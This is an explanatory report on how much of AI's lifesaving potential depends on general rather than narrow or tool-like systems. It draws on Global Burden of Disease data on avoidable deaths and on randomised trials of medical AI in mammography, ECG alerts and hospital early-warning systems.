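# How much of AI's humanitarian benefit requires general rather than narrow systems

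## Narrow, general and agentic AI, and what the question asks

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) say that general systems, which can do most kinds of intellectual work, will save millions of lives. Critics reply that narrow tools, each built for a single job, could deliver much of that benefit with less risk. Both expect large health gains from AI but disagree about which kind of AI those gains depend on.

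In a November 2026 video for investors, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said that cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease and mental illness would be "relics of the past" in under a decade, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). Two months earlier, he had said that AI could help cure most diseases within five to ten years, as Mion reported in *Anthropic CEO says AI could cure most major diseases within next decade* (2026).

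On the critics' side, the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a ban on developing AI that outperforms all humans at essentially all mental tasks, until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public supports it. According to the same page, though, AI tools "may bring unprecedented health and prosperity". The statement came out in October 2025, and its signatories included AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). How much the two camps disagree depends on what each means by a tool, by general AI, and by saying that a benefit requires general AI.

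### Breadth and agency

Much of the debate conflates an AI system's breadth with its agency. Breadth is the range of tasks the system can do. Agency is the extent to which it acts on the world by itself rather than giving a person something to act on.

A narrow AI system is built for one task or a few related ones, such as reading mammograms or predicting the shapes of proteins, and needs retraining before it can do anything else. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) compares narrow AI with conventional software, noting that a chess program may make moves no person could predict, but it will only play chess. This predictable scope is a major reason critics consider narrow systems safer.

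General AI is a system that can do most kinds of cognitive work. Today's large language models learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write and analyse. This breadth makes them general, though their ability is uneven. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) rates breadth on a proposed scale from 0 to 5, where a program that has mastered a single game scores 1 and a system that can do every human cognitive task scores 5.

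Agency is harder to define. Tool AI gives people outputs to use and does not pursue goals on its own. An agent pursues a goal over many steps and acts on the world without a person approving each step. Lassiter and Bent (2026) point out in *Defining AI Agents* that the field has not settled on a definition. For example, OpenAI stresses that agents accomplish tasks independently on a user's behalf, while Anthropic stresses that the model directs its own process and use of software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel compared seven definitions published between 1995 and 2024. All seven included some form of autonomy, some effect on the surroundings and the pursuit of a goal. Only some explicitly included breadth, so a system can be an agent and still be narrow.

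Crossing the two properties gives four kinds of system.

| | Tool: a person acts on its output | Agent: it acts over many steps by itself |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow** | A mammogram reader | A driverless car |
| **General** | A language model checking a clinician's notes | An autonomous AI researcher |

The mammogram reader and the autonomous researcher are easy to classify, because the first is narrow and not agentic and the second is both general and agentic. The driverless car and the language model are harder, because the car is agentic but narrow, while the model is general but may only answer prompts. The estimate of how much benefit requires general systems depends a good deal on how these two are classified.

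A driverless car has a lot of autonomy but little generality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel gave Waymo's cars 4 out of 5 for autonomy and 2 for generality, and gave ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot, 2 for autonomy and 3 for generality. A policy against general AI would leave the car on the road, while a policy against agents might remove it and allow any crashes it would have prevented. Even in this case, the line between narrow and general AI is unclear. Aguirre notes that driving is nominally a narrow task, but doing it reliably enough to be safe takes extensive knowledge of the world.

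The language model that checks a clinician's notes is an example of decision support, software that advises a health worker who remains responsible for the decision. People disagree about whether to call such a model narrow. In *Artificial general intelligence*, a warning about the technology, the general practitioner Armitage (2025) classes every AI system then available as narrow. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) attributes the same view to most experts, and lists ChatGPT with the voice assistants Siri and Alexa. In this usage, "narrow" covers everything that falls short of a human's all-round ability. Aguirre considers the label misleading for language models because, although they are trained only to predict text, doing that well takes so many different abilities that the result is a general system. Calling them general seems better for medicine, where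 the same model can summarise a record, query a prescription and explain a diagnosis to a patient without retraining for each.

The answer depends on whether the question contrasts general systems with narrow ones or agents with tools. Suppose a general model flags a dangerous prescription, the clinician corrects it, and the patient lives. This life counts for general AI under the first contrast and for tools under the second, so either camp could truthfully cite the case.

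Critics mostly have a wider category than narrow AI in mind. The "Tool AI" that Aguirre recommends includes both narrow systems and general ones of roughly human ability, under guaranteed human control, and the Future of Life Institute's statement would prohibit only superintelligence. The claim that tools are enough is therefore weaker than the claim that narrow AI is enough, and easier to defend. Developers' boldest claims concern autonomous AI researchers. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei (2024) describes a "virtual biologist" that designs and runs experiments and invents new methods, and insists that this is different from "merely a tool to analyze data". He cites AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's protein-structure system, as a proof of principle, but calls it a narrow tool in a narrow domain. A successful trial of a language model as an adviser would not establish the claim about virtual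 biologists or show that narrow systems suffice.

A general model's place in the table also depends on how people deploy it. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel contrast a medical AI that suggests diagnoses for a physician to review with one that administers treatment through connected devices. The same underlying model could do either job with different software around it. Aguirre concedes that it may be hard to build a very capable general system that people can't easily make autonomous. A general tool, unlike a mammogram reader, thus carries some of the risk that critics hope to avoid.

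Superintelligence is AI that substantially exceeds the best humans in nearly all cognitive work, so the term covers level of ability as well as breadth. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go better than any person, does not qualify because it is superhuman at only one thing. In principle, very high ability does not require a single general agent. Slate Star Codex's *Book Review* (2019) describes an older proposal for a collection of superhuman services, each confined to its own domain, with no more reason to merge them than to merge a translation program with AlphaGo. The term "artificial general intelligence", or AGI, blurs ability and breadth. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) notes that people often use it as shorthand for various kinds of highly capable system.

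### Three meanings of "requires"

The claim that a medical benefit requires general AI can mean three very different things: that without general AI the benefit would be impossible, would come more slowly, or would cost more.

Imagine a country where 100,000 people a year die of causes that better care or policy could have averted. With narrow AI the toll would eventually fall to 70,000, and with general AI as well it would fall to 50,000. Of the 50,000 deaths averted each year, 20,000 depend on general AI, which is 40 percent. In symbols, if *A* is the number of deaths with neither kind of AI, *N* the number with narrow AI only and *G* the number with both, the share of the benefit that is impossible without general AI is

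(*N* − *G*) / (*A* − *G*).

Now suppose that narrow AI could also bring the toll down to 50,000, but ten years later than general AI would. The share that is impossible without general AI drops to zero, but if 20,000 more people died in each of those ten years, the delay would still lead to 200,000 more deaths.

The more careful writers on both sides are arguing about speed. Amodei predicts that AI could compress into five to ten years the progress human biologists would otherwise make in 50 to 100, which implies that people would eventually make the same progress without it. Aguirre holds that tools can yield "(almost) everything humanity wants", but accepts that a cure for all diseases will take longer without AGI, which he calls "a real cost". The historian Yuval Noah Harari goes further and calls superintelligence "completely unnecessary" (quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists,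 Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Harari may be right that every cure can be found without it, but the wait could still be long. For people who are already ill, a cure in 50 years is hardly different from no cure, which is why the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares superintelligence to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". Bostrom (2026) develops the case in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*.

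Cost gets less attention, and it can favor either narrow or general systems. A single narrow system can be very cheap to build. By Aguirre's figures, AlphaFold took about one hundred-thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, a large language model released in 2023. But a hundred medical tasks may need a hundred narrow systems, each with its own data, testing and upkeep, while one general model could spread its cost over all of them. The money could also be spent on something else. In the Center for Humane Technology's interview *Why Superintelligence Won't Cure Cancer*, a writer whose father died of cancer doubts that putting capital into a race to superintelligence is the best way to save lives. When a health budget is fixed, spending more for the same benefit also leads to deaths, because the extra money comes out of other care.

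### Deaths as the measure, and how trials count them

Deaths are the most workable main measure for this comparison. Most countries record them, they mean the same thing in a trial in Sweden and a clinic in Kenya, and counting them takes less judgement than scoring pain or mood. The most useful count here is of avoidable deaths, those that would not have occurred at the death rates of the best-performing health systems.

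Counting only avoidable deaths would favour AI that spreads known treatments over AI that might discover new ones. The measure takes the best existing medicine as its standard, so it leaves out most deaths from Alzheimer's disease, which no health system can yet cure. Discovery is central to the developers' case, so new cures need to be assessed separately.

A count of deaths also misses much of the harm that illness does. An operation that restores sight, a drug that ends chronic pain and a treatment that lifts severe depression may barely change the death rate. Poverty, too, does harm well beyond the deaths it causes. Mental health and poverty are two of the five areas in which Amodei expects the greatest gains, so counting deaths captures only part of what the developers promise. In a plain count, the death of a newborn also counts the same as the death of a 90-year-old. Measuring years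 of life lost corrects for this by weighting each death by how much longer the person could have expected to live, but it still leaves out disability and pain.

Crediting an AI system with saving a life requires knowing the counterfactual, or what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe this for an individual patient, but a randomised trial can estimate it for groups. Researchers randomly assign patients or clinics to the system or to usual care. This makes the groups alike on average in age, illness and even traits nobody measured, so any later difference between them comes from the system or from luck, and researchers can calculate how likely luck alone would be to produce a difference that large. Comparing hospitals that bought an AI system with hospitals that did not gives much weaker evidence, because the buyers may already have been richer or better run.

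Deaths are hard to use as an outcome in trials because they are rare. Suppose that 4 in every 1,000 people in a screening programme would die of the disease over ten years, and that AI cuts those deaths by a tenth. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference at the usual standard of statistical significance, a trial would need about 370,000 people in each group, and few trials are nearly that large.

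Most researchers therefore measure a surrogate outcome, which stands in for death or illness, such as the number of cancers detected or errors in clinical notes. Studies that use surrogates finish sooner and need fewer patients, but surrogates can mislead. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because irregular heartbeats predicted death. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial then found that more patients died on two of the drugs than on a placebo. Similarly, an AI system that finds more cancers may save lives, or it may find tumours that would never have harmed anyone.

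A trial of an AI system that reads mammograms can compare it with ordinary reading by radiologists. The claim that saving lives requires general AI is harder to test, because the comparison has to be with a world that already makes full use of narrow tools. No randomized trial can make that comparison, so this part of the answer has to rest on models, past experience and argument.

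## Burden-of-disease data on which deaths are avoidable and why they still happen

*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (GBD 2023 Causes of Death Collaborators, 2025) estimates that about 60 million people died in 2023. The paper is part of the Global Burden of Disease study (GBD), an international project that has estimated deaths and illness by cause, age, sex and country for more than 30 years. Non-communicable diseases such as heart disease, cancer and diabetes caused 44.8 million of the deaths, about three in four. Infections, poor nutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth together caused 10.3 million, and injuries caused 4.9 million.

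Counting years of life lost instead of deaths gives more weight to deaths at young ages. The GBD measures these years against life expectancy at the lowest death rates found in any country, so a death soon after birth counts as about 90 years lost and an average death from heart disease as about 20. Infections, poor nutrition and complications of pregnancy and birth account for 17 percent of deaths but 31 percent of the years lost. The table shows ten large causes in 2023.

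| Cause | Deaths (millions) | Years of life lost (millions) | Years lost per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ischaemic heart disease (narrowed arteries) | 8.9 | 183 | 20 |
| Stroke | 6.8 | 140 | 21 |
| Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease | 3.4 | 60 | 17 |
| Lower respiratory infections, such as pneumonia | 2.5 | 98 | 39 |
| Lung cancer | 2.0 | 46 | 23 |
| Neonatal disorders | 1.6 | 146 | 90 |
| Road injuries | 1.3 | 67 | 50 |
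| Diarrhoeal diseases | 1.1 | 50 | 45 |
| Tuberculosis | 1.0 | 38 | 37 |
| Malaria | 0.7 | 49 | 73 |
| All causes | 60.0 | 1,809 | 30 |

The GBD collaborators describe neonatal disorders as the leading cause of years of life lost, although heart disease leads in the table. They rank causes by age-standardised rates, which re-weight each country's figures to a standard population so that young and old countries can be compared fairly. That standard population has a larger share of infants than the world has today, so neonatal disorders rank first even though heart disease now accounts for more years of life lost in total.

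### How researchers estimate deaths that nobody recorded

Many countries do not record why people die, so the GBD relies heavily on statistical models. The best data come from vital registration, in which a doctor certifies the cause of each death and the state keeps the record. The GBD collaborators had such data from 83 countries for 2020, 67 for 2021 and only 38 for 2022. Elsewhere they use surveys, censuses, cancer registries, police records and verbal autopsies, in which an interviewer asks the family about the person's symptoms before death.

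The team then corrects the records. Death certificates often list something too vague to be an underlying cause, such as "heart failure" or "old age". Researchers call these entries garbage codes, and the team reassigns them to likely causes. It excludes any source in which the worst garbage codes make up more than half of the deaths, and any that captures less than half of the deaths in its area. It scales up the rest to full coverage. For 214 of the causes, software fits many statistical models, tests how well each predicts data that the team held back, and combines the results. The result is an estimate for every cause, age group and country, including countries that reported no causes of death.

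Estimates of deaths are less certain where the data are thin. For heart disease, the 95 percent range runs from 8.0 to 9.7 million deaths. For malaria, which kills mostly in African countries with weak death registration, it runs from 261,000 to 1.26 million. A prediction that a new technology will avert a tenth of malaria deaths therefore relies on a total that could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction.

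### How much illness comes from known risks

A companion GBD paper, *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors*, estimates how much of the world's ill health comes from risks that people could in principle change. It measures ill health in disability-adjusted life-years, which add years lived with illness or disability, weighted by severity, to years lost through early death. Of 2.80 billion such years in 2023, it attributes 1.27 billion, or 45 percent, to 88 risks. The five largest were high blood pressure, fine-particle air pollution, high blood sugar, smoking, and low birthweight or premature birth.

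The basic calculation compares the world as it is with one in which exposure is at its least harmful level. If a share *p* of people smoke, and smoking multiplies their risk of a disease by *R*, the fraction of cases that would disappear without smoking is

*p*(*R* − 1) / (1 + *p*(*R* − 1)).

If a third of people smoke and smoking quadruples the risk of a disease, half of all cases are due to smoking. Real exposures vary in degree, so the GBD calculations are more elaborate, but they use the same logic.

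The 45 percent is a share of total burden, including disability, so it does not mean that 45 percent of deaths are preventable. Some of the risks are also much easier to change than others. Cheap, old drugs lower high blood pressure, which alone accounts for 8.4 percent of the burden, but doctors can prevent only some premature births.

### Deaths that better care could avert

Kruk, Gage and colleagues (2018), in *Mortality due to low-quality health systems in the universal health coverage era*, estimated how many deaths good health care could prevent among people who are already ill. They used 2016 GBD data for 137 low- and middle-income countries and chose 61 conditions for which health care lowers the risk of death without advanced technology. These include tuberculosis, stroke, appendicitis, breast cancer and complications of birth. For most conditions they counted only deaths before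 age 75, and for diabetes only those before 50, because health systems are less able to prevent deaths at older ages. Their standard of good care was the average of 23 high-income countries that scored at least 90 on an index of universal health coverage.

The method first sets aside the deaths that policy could have prevented. Where a disease was more common in a country than in the reference group, the team assumed that public health measures could have prevented the extra cases. For the remaining cases they compared case fatality, the share of people with a condition who die of it:

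treatable deaths = (*F* − *F*ref) × *C*

Here *F* is the country's case fatality, *F*ref is the average in the reference countries, and *C* is the number of cases left after removing the preventable ones. The team ran the calculation for each age group and sex and summed the results. They removed no cases of tuberculosis or vaccine-preventable diseases, because preventing these is part of the health system's job.

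Suppose a country has 100,000 cases of pneumonia a year and 3 percent of the patients die, which makes 3,000 deaths. Pneumonia is a fifth less common in the reference countries, so 20,000 of the cases, and the 600 deaths they led to, were preventable. Only 1 percent of patients die in the reference countries, so (0.03 − 0.01) × 80,000 = 1,600 deaths among the remaining 80,000 cases were treatable. The other 800 people would have died even with the best existing care.

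Kruk and colleagues then divided the treatable deaths between people who received poor care and people who received none. Household surveys measure how many people seek care, but not how often those who don't seek it die, so the team assumed a higher case fatality rate for non-users, based on the worse-performing countries in the same region. Suppose that a quarter of the remaining patients in the imaginary country, 20,000 people, never see a health worker, and that 3.6 percent of them die. Lack of care then accounts for (0.036 − 0.01) × 20,000 = 520 deaths, and poor care accounts for the other 1,080.

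Of the 19.3 million people who died of the 61 conditions within the chosen ages, 15.6 million died of avoidable causes. Public health and wider policy could have prevented 7.0 million of these deaths. Health care could have averted the other 8.6 million; 5.0 million of those people received poor care and 3.6 million received none. Cardiovascular disease caused a third of the treatable deaths, and the team attributed 84 percent of those to poor care. Poor care explained only 11 percent of the 477,000 treatable cancer deaths, because so few cancer patients had reached care.

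Kruk and colleagues defined "poor-quality care" broadly. They assumed that once a patient seeks help, the health system is responsible for correct treatment and follow-up. Failures of quality therefore include a patient dropping out of HIV treatment, a woman bleeding to death in a clinic with no blood supply, and a doctor missing a diagnosis. For chronic diseases such as diabetes, they counted a single visit to a health facility in the past year as using care. Some of the surveys of health care use also dated from 2002–03. The split between poor care and no care is therefore less certain than the total, although poor care was the larger problem in every variant of the analysis the team tried.

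The total has probably changed little since 2016, but heart disease, stroke and diabetes probably account for a larger share of treatable deaths today than they did then, and infections for a smaller one. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* reports that age-standardised burden fell between 2010 and 2023 by 49 percent for diarrhoeal diseases, 43 percent for HIV, 42 percent for tuberculosis and 17 percent for neonatal disorders. Over the same years, the burden of non-communicable diseases grew from 1.45 to 1.80 billion disability-adjusted life-years, largely because populations grew and aged.

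The 15.6 million figure excludes avoidable deaths in rich countries. Kruk and colleagues cite an earlier estimate by Nolte and McKee that good care could avert 21 percent of deaths before age 75 among men in these countries and 30 percent among women.

### What counts as avoidable

The number of avoidable deaths depends heavily on the baseline, the hypothetical world that researchers compare with the real one. Kruk and colleagues reran their analysis with several baselines. The table compares their results, which cover 61 conditions in 137 countries, with worldwide estimates based on two more ambitious baselines.

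| Baseline | Result |
|---|---|
| Care as good as in China, Cuba, Costa Rica and Chile | 5.6 million treatable deaths |
| Care as good as in 23 high-income countries, after setting aside preventable cases | 8.6 million treatable deaths |
| The same care, without setting aside preventable cases | 13.3 million treatable deaths |
| The same care, plus disease no more common than in those countries | 15.6 million avoidable deaths |
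| The 88 risks at their least harmful levels | 45 percent of global disease burden |
| No disease, injury or ageing | All 60 million deaths |

The first four baselines require no new medical knowledge, since some country has already reached them. The last requires much new knowledge, including how to treat ageing itself, which some researchers regard as a target in its own right. People who promise to end disease and people who want to spread existing care can both speak of saving millions of lives but mean different deaths.

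Age makes the choice of baseline harder. The GBD collaborators report that women who die of ischaemic heart disease die at an average age of 61 in South Sudan and 88 in Switzerland. They suggest that prevention and early detection would suit South Sudan, while care in Switzerland might focus more on comfort. The best existing care could postpone many of the South Sudanese deaths by decades. The Swiss women already have some of the best care in the world, so only new treatments would help them much.

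A person saved from one cause of death later dies of another, a problem epidemiologists call competing risks. In adults, the risk of dying roughly doubles with every eight years of age. If a cure eliminated a disease responsible for a quarter of deaths at every adult age, adults' risk of dying would fall to three-quarters of what it was, which is the risk people now face about 3.3 years earlier in life (8 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 3.3). The cure would avert a quarter of adult deaths in its first year. But it would lengthen the average adult life by only about three years, whereas a newborn who survives a difficult birth may gain a whole lifetime.

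Competing risks also mean that the benefits of different cures do not simply add up. If a man would die of a heart attack at 80, or of cancer at 82 if he survived the heart attack, curing the cancer gains him nothing unless the heart attack is also prevented. Years of life lost overstate the benefit for frail people, because researchers credit each averted death with the full life expectancy for that age, even though an 80-year-old with heart disease often has failing kidneys or lungs as well.

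One way to limit these problems is to measure the chance of dying before a fixed age, as the Lancet Commission on Investing in Health did in its 2024 report *Global Health 2050*. The commission concluded that, with targeted investment, countries could by mid-century halve the probability of dying before 70, a goal it called "50 by 50". It recommended concentrating on 15 conditions that account for most of the gap in life expectancy between the healthiest regions and the rest. Eight are infections or conditions of mothers and newborns, including malaria, tuberculosis and diarrhoea. The other seven are non-communicable diseases and injuries, including heart disease, diabetes, road crashes and suicide. The plan relies mainly on treatments and policies that already exist.

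### Why avoidable deaths still happen

Deaths persist for five broad reasons. Sometimes nobody knows how to prevent them. In other cases, a health worker makes a wrong decision, there are too few trained staff, money and supplies run out, or policy or behaviour keeps causing the disease.

Gaps in medical knowledge are easiest to see where death rates have barely moved. Pancreatic cancer killed 553,000 people in 2023, and its age-standardised death rate was about the same as in 2000, while the rate for stomach cancer nearly halved. The GBD collaborators also found that the age-standardised death rate from Alzheimer's disease and other dementias has risen since 1990. Neither pancreatic cancer nor dementia is among the 61 conditions that Kruk and colleagues studied, so any deaths averted by preventing or curing them would be in addition to the 15.6 million.

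Wrong decisions include missed diagnoses, unsuitable drugs and late referrals. The 5.0 million deaths from poor-quality care, about a third of all avoidable deaths in the countries and conditions studied, are a rough ceiling on deaths from wrong decisions. The true figure is probably much lower, because poor care also includes empty pharmacies and patients lost to follow-up. The ceiling is rough because the method can count some deaths from wrong decisions as preventable rather than treatable, such as a fatal heart attack years after a doctor failed to treat high blood pressure.

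Better knowledge among health workers does not always lead to better care either, because they do not always give the treatment they know is right. Kruk and colleagues cite research on this "know-do gap" in treating childhood diarrhoea and pneumonia in rural India. Advice cannot close the gap if health workers lack time or a patient expects an injection.

India also shows the effects of a shortage of skilled staff. Through the Janani Suraksha Yojana programme, the government paid women to give birth in health facilities, and more than 50 million did. Survival of mothers and newborns did not improve. The programme got more women to use health facilities, but many of the births took place in primary care centres whose staff lacked the skills to handle complications.

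Deaths from well-understood diseases can fall quickly where money and supplies arrive. Measles killed about 763,000 people in 2000 and 144,000 in 2023, and preventing the remaining deaths requires no scientific breakthrough, because a vaccine has existed since the 1960s. Years of life lost to all vaccine-preventable diseases fell by two-thirds between 1990 and 2023, from 178 million to 60 million. The GBD collaborators credit sustained funding and international cooperation as well as the vaccines.

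That funding is now shrinking. *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* warns that major cuts to health aid could reverse these gains, with the worst effects in low-income countries. The Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation, which coordinates the GBD, estimated that health aid fell by about a fifth between 2024 and 2025. The charity evaluator GiveWell estimates that the most cost-effective programmes it recommends, such as mosquito nets and preventive malaria drugs for children, save a life for a few thousand dollars. At $5,000 a life, $1 billion would save 200,000 people. Not all health aid achieves that, and the cheapest opportunities would run out as spending grew, but this cost per life is a useful benchmark for any new technology meant to save lives in the same countries.

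Policy and behaviour explain many of the 7.0 million preventable deaths. Smoking and air pollution are among the largest risks in the GBD, and doctors can do little about either on their own. Road injuries depend on speed limits, helmets, vehicles and street design. Between 2000 and 2023, a man's chance of dying in a road crash before age 70 fell by 21 percent worldwide, but it nearly tripled in Uganda and more than tripled in Sierra Leone. War killed a further 159,000 people in 2023, and it also destroys clinics that other patients need.

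Many patients face several of these obstacles at once. Severe bleeding in pregnancy and childbirth killed about 52,000 women in 2023. To survive it, a woman has to reach a clinic in time, find trained staff there, have them recognise the danger, and get the right drug or a transfusion. If each step succeeded 80 percent of the time, independently of the others, 41 percent of women would get everything they need (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). If AI made recognition perfect, the figure would rise to 51 percent, and the other 49 percent would still lack transport, staff or supplies.

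## Randomised trials of narrow medical AI

Most narrow medical AI reads scans, heart traces or patient records to recognise who needs attention, which is one of several steps between falling ill and surviving. Researchers have tested dozens of these systems in randomised trials, but few of the trials were designed to count deaths.

### Mammograms and missed cancers

The largest trial of AI in cancer screening is MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), which ran within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported screening or the usual method, in which two radiologists read every mammogram. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

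In the trial that Lång, Josefsson and colleagues report in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, software called Transpara gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10, calibrated so that about a tenth of scans received each score. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. In earlier studies, that top tenth had contained 87 to 90 percent of the cancers that screening detected. For scores of 8 and above, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists saw the marks only after first reading the scan without them.

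The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are breast cancers diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next round is due, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. Some are tumours that a radiologist missed, while others grew too fast for screening to catch or did not show up on a mammogram. They tend to be aggressive and have a relatively poor prognosis (*AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*), so a good screening programme has few of them. The table combines the final results with figures from Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected*, and from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

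| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Screen readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of known cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The AI group had 12 percent fewer interval cancers, but this does not establish that AI reduces them. MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin. Lång and colleagues were willing to accept up to 20 percent more interval cancers, given how much work the AI might save. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.20, so the AI passed the test, but the interval also includes 1, which would mean no difference.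 If AI had no effect on interval cancers, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 41 percent of the time. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, calls the reduction nonsignificant. To have an 80 percent chance of confirming a true reduction of this size, a trial would need about 590,000 women in each group, 11 times as many as MASAI had.

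The estimated difference is 0.21 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 women screened, or one avoided for about every 4,800 women (1,000 / 0.21). The confidence interval in The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* is wide, from one cancer avoided per 1,400 women to one extra per 3,600.

The number of deaths averted cannot be calculated from these figures, because many women survive an interval cancer and some would die even if a radiologist had found the tumour at screening. If a fifth of women with an interval cancer would die of it, and earlier detection would save half of them, averting one death would take about 48,000 screenings. Both fractions are assumptions, and MASAI's two-year follow-up was too short to observe most deaths from breast cancer. Earlier randomised trials showed that mammography reduces deaths, but they compared screening with no screening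 rather than one way of reading the scans with another.

The extra cancers found at screening are also hard to interpret. Radiologists with AI found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer cancers appeared between rounds. Randomisation made the groups alike, so dozens of women in the comparison group probably had similar, undetected tumours. Some of those tumours will be found at a later screening, when they are larger. Others may never cause harm, in which case women in the AI group with similar tumours had treatment they did not need. Finding harmless tumours would also raise the share of known cancers found at screening, so the rise in that share from 73.8 to 80.5 percent does not show how many of the extra cancers would have caused harm.

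Hernström and colleagues report some reassuring details about the 76 extra cancers. Of these, 53 were invasive, but most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes. The other 23 were in situ, meaning they had not spread beyond where they began, and about half were high-grade, the type most likely to become dangerous. Lång says in The ASCO Post's *Randomized Trial Shows AI-Supported Mammography Improves Sensitivity and Lowers Interval Cancer Rate* that studies of later screening rounds will help clarify the long-term benefits and risks.

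MASAI's firmest result is that radiologists did 44 percent fewer readings. The rate of false alarms was 1.5 percent in both groups. Where radiologists are scarce, the time saved could help other patients, but the trial did not measure whether it did. The method still needs at least one radiologist to read every scan.

### Electrocardiograms and deaths in hospital

In 2024 the cardiologist Eric Topol reviewed all 88 published randomised trials of medical AI and found that none had deaths as its main outcome. A trial from Taiwan then became the first to do so, as Topol reported in *When medical AI is lifesaving*.

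*AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of software that uses an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity, to estimate a patient's risk of dying. The trial involved 39 doctors and 15,965 patients at two hospitals. For about half of the patients, the doctor received a text message within minutes if the ECG indicated a high risk, which it did for roughly a tenth of that group. The researchers asked doctors to take the alert seriously but let them decide what to do, according to *Can EKGs read by AI save lives?* (Merschel, 2023).

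Within 90 days, 3.6 percent of patients in the alert group had died, compared with 4.3 percent in the comparison group, or about one death averted for every 140 patients. The hazard ratio, which compares the rates at which patients died in the two groups, was 0.83. Its 95 percent confidence interval ran from 0.70 to 0.99, so the true benefit could be as large as one death averted per 80 patients or as small as one per 2,300.

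Most of the benefit was among patients with high-risk ECGs, who received more intensive care when their doctors got an alert. Their risk of death was 31 percent lower than that of similar patients whose doctors got no alert. Chin Lin, who led the study, told Merschel that the alerts helped most when patients had no obvious signs of serious illness, because doctors would have treated the others intensively anyway. Among high-risk patients, 0.2 percent died from heart problems when doctors got alerts, compared with 2.4 percent when they didn't. Each group had roughly 800 such patients, so about 2 died with alerts and 19 without. Because there were so few deaths, the difference of more than 90 percent probably overstates the real effect.

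It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from the AI's predictions. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they have not fully established how the alerts reduced deaths. Rohan Khera, a Yale cardiologist who was not involved, told Merschel that patients may have done better simply because doctors spent more time with them and ran more tests. This may not matter to a hospital if the alerts direct attention to the right patients. But a simpler score based on pulse and blood pressure might have worked as well, and the trial did not compare the two. Many of the researchers could also profit from sales of the system outside Taiwan's military hospitals.

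No independent group appears to have repeated the trial. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a review published in August 2026, included no other randomised trial that reported a mortality benefit as its primary outcome. The same Taiwanese group ran the closest follow-up, which tested a different algorithm. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) randomised 13,631 hospital patients to test whether AI could spot low ejection fraction, a condition in which the heart pumps out too little of its blood with each beat. Doctors with the AI newly diagnosed it in 1.5 percent of patients, compared with 1.1 percent for doctors without the AI. Deaths within 30 days were almost the same, at 4.3 and 4.5 percent, with a hazard ratio of 1.00.

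This null result is only weak evidence about whether the extra diagnoses save lives. The AI led to about 27 more diagnoses among 6,840 patients. Even if treatment had prevented a death within the month in every case, the death rate would have fallen by only 0.4 percentage points, which is within the trial's margin of error. Treatment for a weak heart also takes longer than a month to have its full effect.

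AI can also speed up urgent treatment. *Randomized Controlled Trials Evaluating Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Care* describes another Taiwanese trial, with 43,234 patients, in which software alerted doctors to ECGs showing a severe heart attack. For emergency patients, the median time from arrival to the procedure that reopens the blocked artery fell from 96 minutes to 82. Faster treatment generally improves survival, but the time saved is only a surrogate for that outcome.

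### Alerts for patients who are getting worse

Hospital patients often show warning signs for hours before their hearts stop or they need intensive care, so many hospitals use software to detect decline. The trial with the most striking result tested a system called CONCERN, which uses patterns in nurses' records, such as how often they check on a patient, to estimate how worried the nurses are. It shows the care team a green, yellow or red icon, updated hourly.

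In *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024) randomised 74 units, rather than individual patients, in four US hospitals. Across 60,893 hospital stays, they counted 181 deaths in units with CONCERN and 265 in units without it. After adjusting for differences between patients, they estimated that CONCERN cut the risk of death by 36 percent. The trial later appeared in Nature Medicine, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives*.

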